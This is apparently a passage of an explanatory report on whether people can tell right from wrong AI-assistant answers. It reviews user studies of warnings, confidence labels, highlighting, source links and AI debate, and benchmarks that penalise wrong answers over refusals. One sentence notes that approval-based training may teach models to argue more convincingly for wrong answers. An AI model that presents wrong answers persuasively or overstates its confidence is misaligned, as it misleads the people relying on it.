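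The researchers scored the estimates by how often a person would have more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored 59 or 60%. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 75 to 78%, so they contained information about likely mistakes that readers couldn't get from the text. Participants did better when the wording of the answers reflected that information.

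People also became more confident as the explanations got longer, but they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, which is no reliable difference. Users may therefore think an assistant that writes more is more accurate than an equally good one that writes less.

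Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% of the selected questions right. Current assistants make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, but there is no obvious reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be easier to spot.

Participants in that study also had to judge from the text alone, while most people can check an answer online. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot, and deliberately made three of the answers wrong. Participants could check the answers by questioning the chatbot further, pressing a button for a web search or using any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

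Checking was mostly a habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants were not measurably more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. If people check the same way whatever the chatbot tells them, they will catch some mistakes, but they aren't judging which answers need checking.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate either. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The intended answer was Colombia, but Venezuela ranks higher in a Wikipedia list. Yazan and colleagues also suspect that people settled for the first page that supported the chatbot's answer.

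People who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right. But each person did no better on the questions where they consulted more of these tools, so more capable users may just be more likely to consult them.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as someone with average trust. Over all six questions, trusting participants were no more or less accurate than sceptics. Participants rated their trust after the task, though, so the ratings may partly reflect how well they thought the chatbot had done.

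Half the participants got a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. It raised agreement with right answers almost as much, but that effect and the effect across all answers both narrowly missed statistical significance. The simplest reading is that a friendly tone makes people agree somewhat more whether the answer is right or wrong, but the evidence is weak. Warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right.

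### When the user's question is part of the problem

All these participants were given their questions. In real life, people have to describe their own problem, which can also go wrong. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave each of 1,298 British adults one or two of ten written medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions that led to their choice. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth used whatever they normally would, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

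When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a chatbot.

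Much of the loss happened during the conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out part of the information needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later.

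Much of the rest was lost when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. They would have done almost as well by picking at random from the suggestions.

A user's experience of an assistant therefore depends on her questions as well as on the assistant's knowledge. Command R+ did worst with the full scenarios but best in conversation, though its lead was small and could be due to chance. A user also sees only her own conversations, so she can't tell whether the assistant gives other people different advice. When two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, the chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

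The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details. People with a real headache may also describe it better than people who have only read about one. But they won't have four doctors' lists of relevant conditions to check the answer against.

### Does expertise solve the problem?

People who know a subject should notice more of an AI's mistakes, but the evidence from medicine is mixed. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors who didn't. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. If the doctors had known when to defer to the AI, they would have done at least as well as it did. So experts can also misjudge an AI system by rejecting its correct answers.

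A trial with 68 medical students had a much more favourable result. According to *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who could use an AI model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who couldn't. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The result shows that AI can help people with some training, but not that the students could tell good advice from bad, because a student who copied a good model's answers without judging them would also have scored well.

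People may also be wrong about how much an assistant helps them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found this in a trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI.

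Before starting, the participants expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The trial shows that experts can misjudge a tool even while they get constant feedback from it, though it measured speed and not whether programmers can spot bad code. A programmer quickly finds out whether the code runs, but she does each task only once, so she doesn't learn how long it would have taken without AI. Similarly, the client who settled her lawsuit doesn't learn what would have happened if she hadn't.

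METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates a more robust finding than the slowdown, and later results support that judgement. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with newer tools, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took about 18% less time for the ten original programmers who took part and about 4% less for 47 new recruits, but both margins of error include no effect.

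The true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One didn't submit jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR (2026) thinks AI probably now speeds programmers up, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. The programmers' optimism may therefore have become more accurate because the tools improved, not because the programmers got better at judging them.

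In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much it raised the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they had learned caution from the first trial, though they may also have become too cautious. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

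### Where experience is a good guide

People may still be able to judge an assistant in some cases. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 ChatGPT users for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*. Most said they could assess its accuracy when they were familiar with the subject, while others relied on outside checks. The claim about familiar subjects is plausible. An accountant who knows the rule, for example, would see at once that the potter can't claim both the allowance and her costs.

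But a user's feeling that she knows a subject is a poor reason to trust her judgement of an answer about it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. They rated their familiarity after answering, though, so agreeing with a confident answer may have made the topic feel more familiar. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who expected to get more than half of similar questions right by themselves were no better at judging the model's answers than those who expected to do worse. None of these people had to prove their knowledge, so the results don't show that real experts judge answers poorly.

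Easy checks help even people who know little about a subject. Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as the title of a half-remembered film or a formula that should make a column of figures add up. A user can check every such answer instead of one in twenty, without relying on the assistant's explanation.

Quick feedback helps a programmer compare assistants because she can connect each result with the assistant that produced the answer. Participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues had no chance to get to know a particular system, but a programmer who uses the same two assistants every day can build up a record of each. Her record covers only the faults that show up quickly, so she may learn which assistant writes working code but not which one leaves more security holes.

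Users can also easily check an assistant by asking questions whose answers they already have. One participant in the study by Bean and colleagues seems to have done something like this, holding back a detail of the scenario and then using it to test the chatbot's suggestions. If an accountant has settled six tax questions for the potter in past years, she can put the same six to both assistants, provided the rules haven't changed. An assistant that is right 60% of the time has a less than 5% chance of getting all six right. The chance is 53% for one that is right 90% of the time and 74% for one that is right 95% of the time. So the test will usually expose a bad assistant but does little to distinguish two good ones, and she learns little from it about how either would handle a new kind of question, such as how to report her first sale abroad.

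## Do warnings, confidence labels and sources help people judge an answer?

The potter's six old tax questions help her choose an assistant, but they don't show whether its answer to a seventh is right. Companies add warnings, statements of how sure the assistant is, highlighting on doubtful words, or links to sources, which might help her judge that answer. She can also ask a second AI to check it.

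Warnings, confidence labels and sources can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or they can make people more suspicious of every answer. Either effect would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, so experiments that count only those can't show which effect occurred. More suspicious people may also reject more right answers, so the most useful experiments count both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected.

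### A warning under every answer

ChatGPT shows users a warning that it can make mistakes, and other assistants have similar warnings. The warning is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't help people tell them apart. It can still help if people trust the assistant too much in general, or if it prompts them to check.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on medical students who were using ChatGPT to reach a diagnosis. The warning made no measurable difference to how the students responded to ChatGPT's advice, according to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also concludes that disclaimers do little, but it relies on ratings by 52 mostly young and technically literate people.

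Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had a more encouraging result. They asked 400 Americans to answer two hard logic questions from a law-school entrance test and to estimate the number of beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group got plain advice, and another got the same advice with a request to verify it. A third saw the model's least certain words in red or pink, and a fourth got the argument for an answer without the answer.

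The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The last two columns use the measured rates to show how often people would decide well with a less accurate and a more accurate AI. If a share *q* of the advice is right, and people accept a share *a* of the right advice and reject a share *r* of the wrong advice, they decide well in *qa* + (1 − *q*)*r* of cases.

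| Form of the advice | Right advice taken | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions if half the advice is right | Good decisions if 90% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| With a request to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

The request to verify improved both rates, and the combined improvement was barely statistically significant. The other two aids clearly helped people reject wrong advice. People also seem to have taken less of the right advice, although that could be chance. If the effect is real, highlighting helps people slightly when half the advice is right but leaves them 11 percentage points worse off when 90% is right. In that case, aids that mainly make people suspicious will do more harm as assistants improve.

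In the jar task, none of the aids reliably improved people's choices between good and bad advice. Participants saw the request to verify at most four times, whereas most users see such a warning every day. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning they see that often.

Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids they reviewed. They consider it more promising to describe where a particular system tends to fail, which helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A note that her assistant often confuses allowances with deductions would help the potter more than a note that it can make mistakes, though someone would first have to discover that it confuses them.

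Another kind of notice, which some people want the law to require, identifies a text as AI-written. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed people persuasive messages about public policies, labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

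Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI. In another, an AI label lowered people's opinion of the adviser's competence but not their willingness to use the advice. Such a label doesn't show whether a claim is true, and chatbot users already know they are dealing with an AI.

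### How sure the assistant is

Unlike a general warning, a confidence display can change from one answer to the next. It might be a percentage ("85% confident"), a label ("high confidence") or a phrase ("I'm not sure, but..."). It helps only if it shows more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and if the user understands it and acts on it.

Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and labels 76 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones "high confidence". Of the 92 labelled answers, 83% are right, hardly more than the 80% a reader could expect without the label. If the assistant instead labelled 72 right answers and only four wrong ones, 95% of the labelled answers would be right, compared with only a third of the unlabelled ones.

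When current models state their confidence in an answer, the figure often does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that models gave high figures to both. The parts of a model that produce the figure respond to the answer it has chosen, largely regardless of whether that answer is true. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

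A company could instead base the display on the model's internal probabilities, which were a better guide to mistakes in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. But their evidence that this helps readers came from a simulation that kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Nobody used an assistant that matched its wording to its internal confidence.

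*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people react to these displays. It combined interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with Americans who already used AI. Four of its six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

The eight people interviewed, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who reads "85%" as "already checked" will check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

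In the survey of 1,000 people, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday questions. About 96% said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. They mostly checked by looking for information online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. One of the least common checks was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

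Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw only the question and answer. Others also saw a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence on how much the sources agreed. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether it had been right, and rated it again.

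People were poor at spotting wrong answers, even though one told them to water a snake plant every day. On a five-point scale, they rated right answers 3.78 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. Among people who saw some kind of confidence indicator, high confidence raised the accuracy rating by 0.15 points compared with low confidence, as much as being correct did. The researchers showed high and low confidence equally often with right and wrong answers, so the experiment shows that people follow such indicators a little, but it doesn't show whether a reliable one would help them.

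The type of indicator made only a small difference to first impressions. Plain labels and source icons earned slightly more trust than percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. These differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, unsurprisingly, since they no longer needed an indicator to judge it. This suggests that a better display can't protect a company's reputation if users find out about its mistakes.

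Learning the answer was wrong cut trust by 1.42 points on average, while learning it was right raised trust by only 0.45. Trust also fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, so Warren and colleagues suggest that displays should err on the side of caution. A company has less reason to follow that advice on subjects where users rarely discover mistakes, because a high-confidence label improves the first impression with little risk of losing trust later.

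People were more sceptical of the medical answers, whichever indicator they saw, both before and after they learned the truth. This caution was general and applied to the correct dose as well as to one five times too high. Warren and colleagues say confidence indicators seemed to work less well on medical answers, but when they analysed the accuracy ratings, they found no reliable difference between topics in the indicators' effect.

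Participants only rated the chatbot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the indicator. Someone about to take the drug might look at it more carefully.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

An assistant can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer. This could save the user a lot of checking, but only if the marks show doubt about the facts. Word-by-word highlighting is usually based on the probability the model gave to each word. In an explanation of a tax rule, "larger" may get a low probability only because "greater" would fit just as well, and a wrong figure may get a high probability.

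Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four of them right and four wrong. All had a degree, and none worked in medicine. They could follow links or search the web before choosing an answer. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a second saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. A third saw doubtful words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

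None of the displays made people more accurate. The group without one got 66% of the questions right and the other groups got 62 to 65%, but the difference wasn't reliable. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. People who saw the diagram opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web less, and some seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

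Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept confidence scores that were too high, as current models' scores often are, so more accurate scores might have helped. But a detailed display of inaccurate scores can leave people less able to catch a mistake, because it discourages them from looking elsewhere.

### Explanations and links

Links to sources let users check an answer without relying on the assistant's own estimate of its accuracy. This works only if the sources are real and relevant, and if users open them or at least see what they contain.

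In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Whether these people relied on an answer depended on whether it came with an explanation, whether the explanation contradicted itself, and whether there were sources. The researchers then gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions each, with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

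| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any aid, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the agreement rates themselves.

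Explanations made people agree more with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But chatbots usually give an explanation too, and when people saw both an explanation and links, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither. If nine in ten of Theta's answers had been right, explanations with links would still have produced the most correct final answers, about 74%, because agreeing would usually have been right.

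Contradictions in an explanation helped people spot wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Such contradictions may become rarer if training on approval teaches models to argue more consistently for wrong answers.

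Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for every question that had them. Some said that having links at all made an answer more believable, which would be a poor reason to believe a chatbot that invents its sources. Theta's links were all real and relevant, but Warren and colleagues interviewed one person who had followed a chatbot's links to websites that didn't exist.

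The people interviewed also wanted to see the exact passage that supported a claim, without having to search a whole page. An earlier experiment by Warren and other colleagues, *Show me the evidence* (2026), tested something similar in fact-checking. The AI pointed to relevant parts of the evidence and explained how they supported its verdict. Unlike the explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, these did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation. Readers may find it easier to spot a bad argument when they can see the evidence behind it. But the researchers warn that quotations chosen selectively or taken out of context could be highly persuasive.

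### A second AI

If the potter asks another assistant to check an answer and the two disagree, she still has to decide which one to believe. If they agree, how much she learns depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If they share half their mistakes, both are right on 85% of questions and both are wrong on 5%, so when they agree, they are right only about 94% of the time.

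In debate, a method for helping people judge an answer, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers proposed it for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison group, people questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one.

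Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with the single adviser stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, which weakens the comparison. Guessing between two options would give 50% accuracy, and people still got many questions wrong after reading up to 600 words on each.

Combining several people's judgements gave better results. When groups voted after the debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, 65.3% of their decisions were right. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve the results further.

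*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) also found that debate helped people more than a single adviser did, this time in judging claims about COVID-19. The benefit was largest for people who already held mainstream scientific views. A single adviser made these people more confident even when they remained wrong.

Debate is less reliable when an AI does the judging, as it would in a product that delivered only a verdict. In tests by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a debate between two assistants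 that both misunderstand the tax rules might not help the potter.

An AI can also help with a question without offering an answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. Splitting the question into smaller ones, which people answered without seeing the model's answers, didn't produce the same pattern. Answering the smaller questions takes more effort, though, and many people use an assistant to avoid effort.

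### Judging an answer and judging an assistant

Even an aid that reliably exposed wrong answers wouldn't show the potter which assistant to use. If one assistant marks a third of its tax answers as doubtful and another marks none, the first may be worse at tax or may disclose more of its uncertainty. She can't compare their confidence percentages either, because each company decides how to calculate its own, so answers that one assistant labels "85%" may be right more often than answers the other labels "95%".

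The aids can also distort her comparison. Links help her notice some mistakes, so an assistant that provides them may seem less accurate than one whose errors are harder to notice. Links can also make a wrong answer seem better justified. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues rated, on a seven-point scale, how well Theta had justified its answers. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links raised its average rating from 2.81 to 3.90.

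People do respond to a tool's record when they can see it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI tool would succeed in drawing various diagrams, then said how much they would pay to use it on a task that could earn them money. Those who had seen it make one error offered an average of 27 cents, compared with 24 after three errors and 21 after five. To produce such a record for tax advice, someone who knows the right answers would have to ask both assistants the same questions and count the mistakes.

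## How can one measure whether a tool leaves people better informed?

Counting an assistant's mistakes measures how often its answers are true, but not what people believe after reading them. The potter may misread a correct rule or not believe a wrong one. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models did much better alone than people did when using them, and testing only the models would not have shown this gap.

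A count of mistakes also leaves out whether the assistant admits what it doesn't know. If it tells the potter that it isn't sure of the rule, she can ask an accountant. An evaluator can therefore measure whether an assistant's output is true, how honest the assistant is about what it doesn't know, and what its users believe afterwards. An assistant may do well on one measure and badly on another.

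### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals

Suppose an evaluator asks two assistants, X and Y, the same 100 tax questions. X gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and declines to answer 16. Y gets 50 right and 2 wrong, and declines 48.

| | X | Y | An assistant that declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Declined | 16 | 48 | 100 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 60% | 50% | 0% |
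| Right answers out of those attempted | 71% | 96% | – |
| Right minus wrong | 36 | 48 | 0 |

X wins on accuracy, which treats a wrong answer and a refusal alike. Y wins if each wrong answer cancels a right one.

Which assistant is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer cancels out *k* right answers, X scores 60 − 24*k* and Y scores 50 − 2*k*, so Y scores higher when *k* is above 10/22, or about 0.45. Someone trying to remember a film title loses only a few seconds to a wrong answer, so *k* is close to zero and X suits her better. Someone working out a drug dose might set *k* at 10, which gives X a score of −180 and Y a score of 30.

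The penalty also determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 75% for the three-point penalty in the earlier training example, but only 50% when a wrong answer cancels one right answer. An assistant tuned for the highest "right minus wrong" score will therefore answer even when it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, which is a low standard for questions about a tax return.

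### Scoring stated confidence

An assistant that puts a percentage on each answer gives the user more information than one that either answers or declines. To check its calibration, an evaluator groups the answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right. If an assistant marks 200 answers "80% confident" and 130 of them (65%) are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points in that group, which is far too large a gap to attribute to chance.

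Good calibration isn't enough by itself. An assistant that gets 60% of questions right and marks every answer "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from its percentages which answers to check. Another assistant might also get 60 of 100 questions right, but mark 50 answers "90%" and the other 50 "30%". If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second are right, it is just as well calibrated, and much more useful because the user can focus on checking the answers marked "30%".

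The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both qualities. The evaluator counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. The assistant that always states 60% scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and the other scores 0.15.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the assistant states *p*, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, so the assistant does best by stating *q*. Exaggerating and hedging too much both make its score worse.

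### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, which tests and compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and rewrote or removed ambiguous ones. The researchers tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the test was hard enough.

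Every question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of a type of coal product, to one decimal place. A second AI model grades the answers, marking "24.8" right, "25" partially right and "28.0" wrong. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain, the grader records the question as not attempted. The models being tested can't search the web. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

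The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. It runs from −100 to 100, and an assistant that declined every question would score 0. In the first results, which Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero.

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and the company defines the rate as

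wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially right answers + questions not attempted)

For the invented assistants, the rate is 24/40 = 60% for X and 2/50 = 4% for Y. This means that when X fails to get a question right, it gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, and otherwise declines or gets part of the way. X answers 24% of all questions wrongly, and 29% of those it attempts, so the 60% is not the share of its answers that are false.

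As a result, an assistant can improve and still have a higher hallucination rate. Suppose X learns the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it used to decline. It now gets 70 right, gets 24 wrong and declines 6, so its rate rises from 60% to 80% even though it makes no more mistakes.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is a partly similar case. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the model got 67.2% of the questions right, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, but those rates imply that wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% of all questions to 23.8%. The extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, so the main score stayed level.

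In October 2026, the company replaced the test with a 3,000-question version, dropping questions that had become too easy. The table shows the three models with the highest main scores in autumn 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 came out. The results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, except the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 5.5, which comes from the company's late-October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

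| Model | Main score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model, but it also guessed on most of the rest. Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is at least slightly more than half the benefit of a right one.

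Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But it wasn't among the top three on the main score, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

These rates also depend on the questions. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported a 15% hallucination rate for Argon at its release, compared with 54% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon's figure was probably higher than 4% because it came from the earlier set of questions. The models' ranking is therefore more informative than their rates. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on models having seen the questions in training, since 86 models scored almost the same on the questions Artificial Analysis has published as on those it keeps secret.

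A bigger problem is that the test differs from ordinary use. The potter's assistant may search the web before it answers, and probably has no instruction to decline when unsure. Her questions are also likely to be easier than the test questions, which the researchers chose because leading models struggled with them. The test is good evidence about what a model remembers and whether it can decline to answer when unsure, if told to, but weaker evidence about how often it will mislead her.

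Anyone who combines the measures into one score also has to decide how much each should count. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy at 10% and the avoidance of hallucination at 5% in the company's overall ranking of models. Out of those 15 points, X would get 8.0, Y would get 9.8, and an assistant that declined every question would get 5.

### Testing the users

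An evaluator has to test people to measure what they believe. Suppose some small traders mark ten statements about tax true or false, research the subject, and mark the statements again. A coin toss decides whether each trader uses an AI assistant or a web search. The assistant group's average score rises from 5.4 to 7.4, a gain of 2.0, and the search group's rises from 5.6 to 7.2, a gain of 1.6. The assistant therefore added 0.4 more correct answers, on average, than the search did.

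The test beforehand matters because the search group happened to start slightly ahead, so comparing only the final scores would have made the assistant's advantage look half as large. The coin toss matters because traders who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't, for example by being younger or more confident. The search group is needed to show whether the assistant does better than searching, since people would probably have looked the rules up anyway.

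Such trials need many people. If individual gains typically differ from the average by about two right answers, an evaluator needs about 390 traders in each group to detect an average difference of 0.4 right answers by the two statistical standards used in the earlier comparison of two assistants. Comparing ten assistants would take almost 4,000 traders, and the evaluator would have to repeat the trial whenever the companies replaced their models.

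*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study political knowledge. Most of its nine authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and one worked at Anthropic, which makes one of the assistants in the study.

They first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous month. Of those who had, 87% considered the information accurate. We can't tell from that figure whether the information was accurate, because people are poor at spotting wrong answers.

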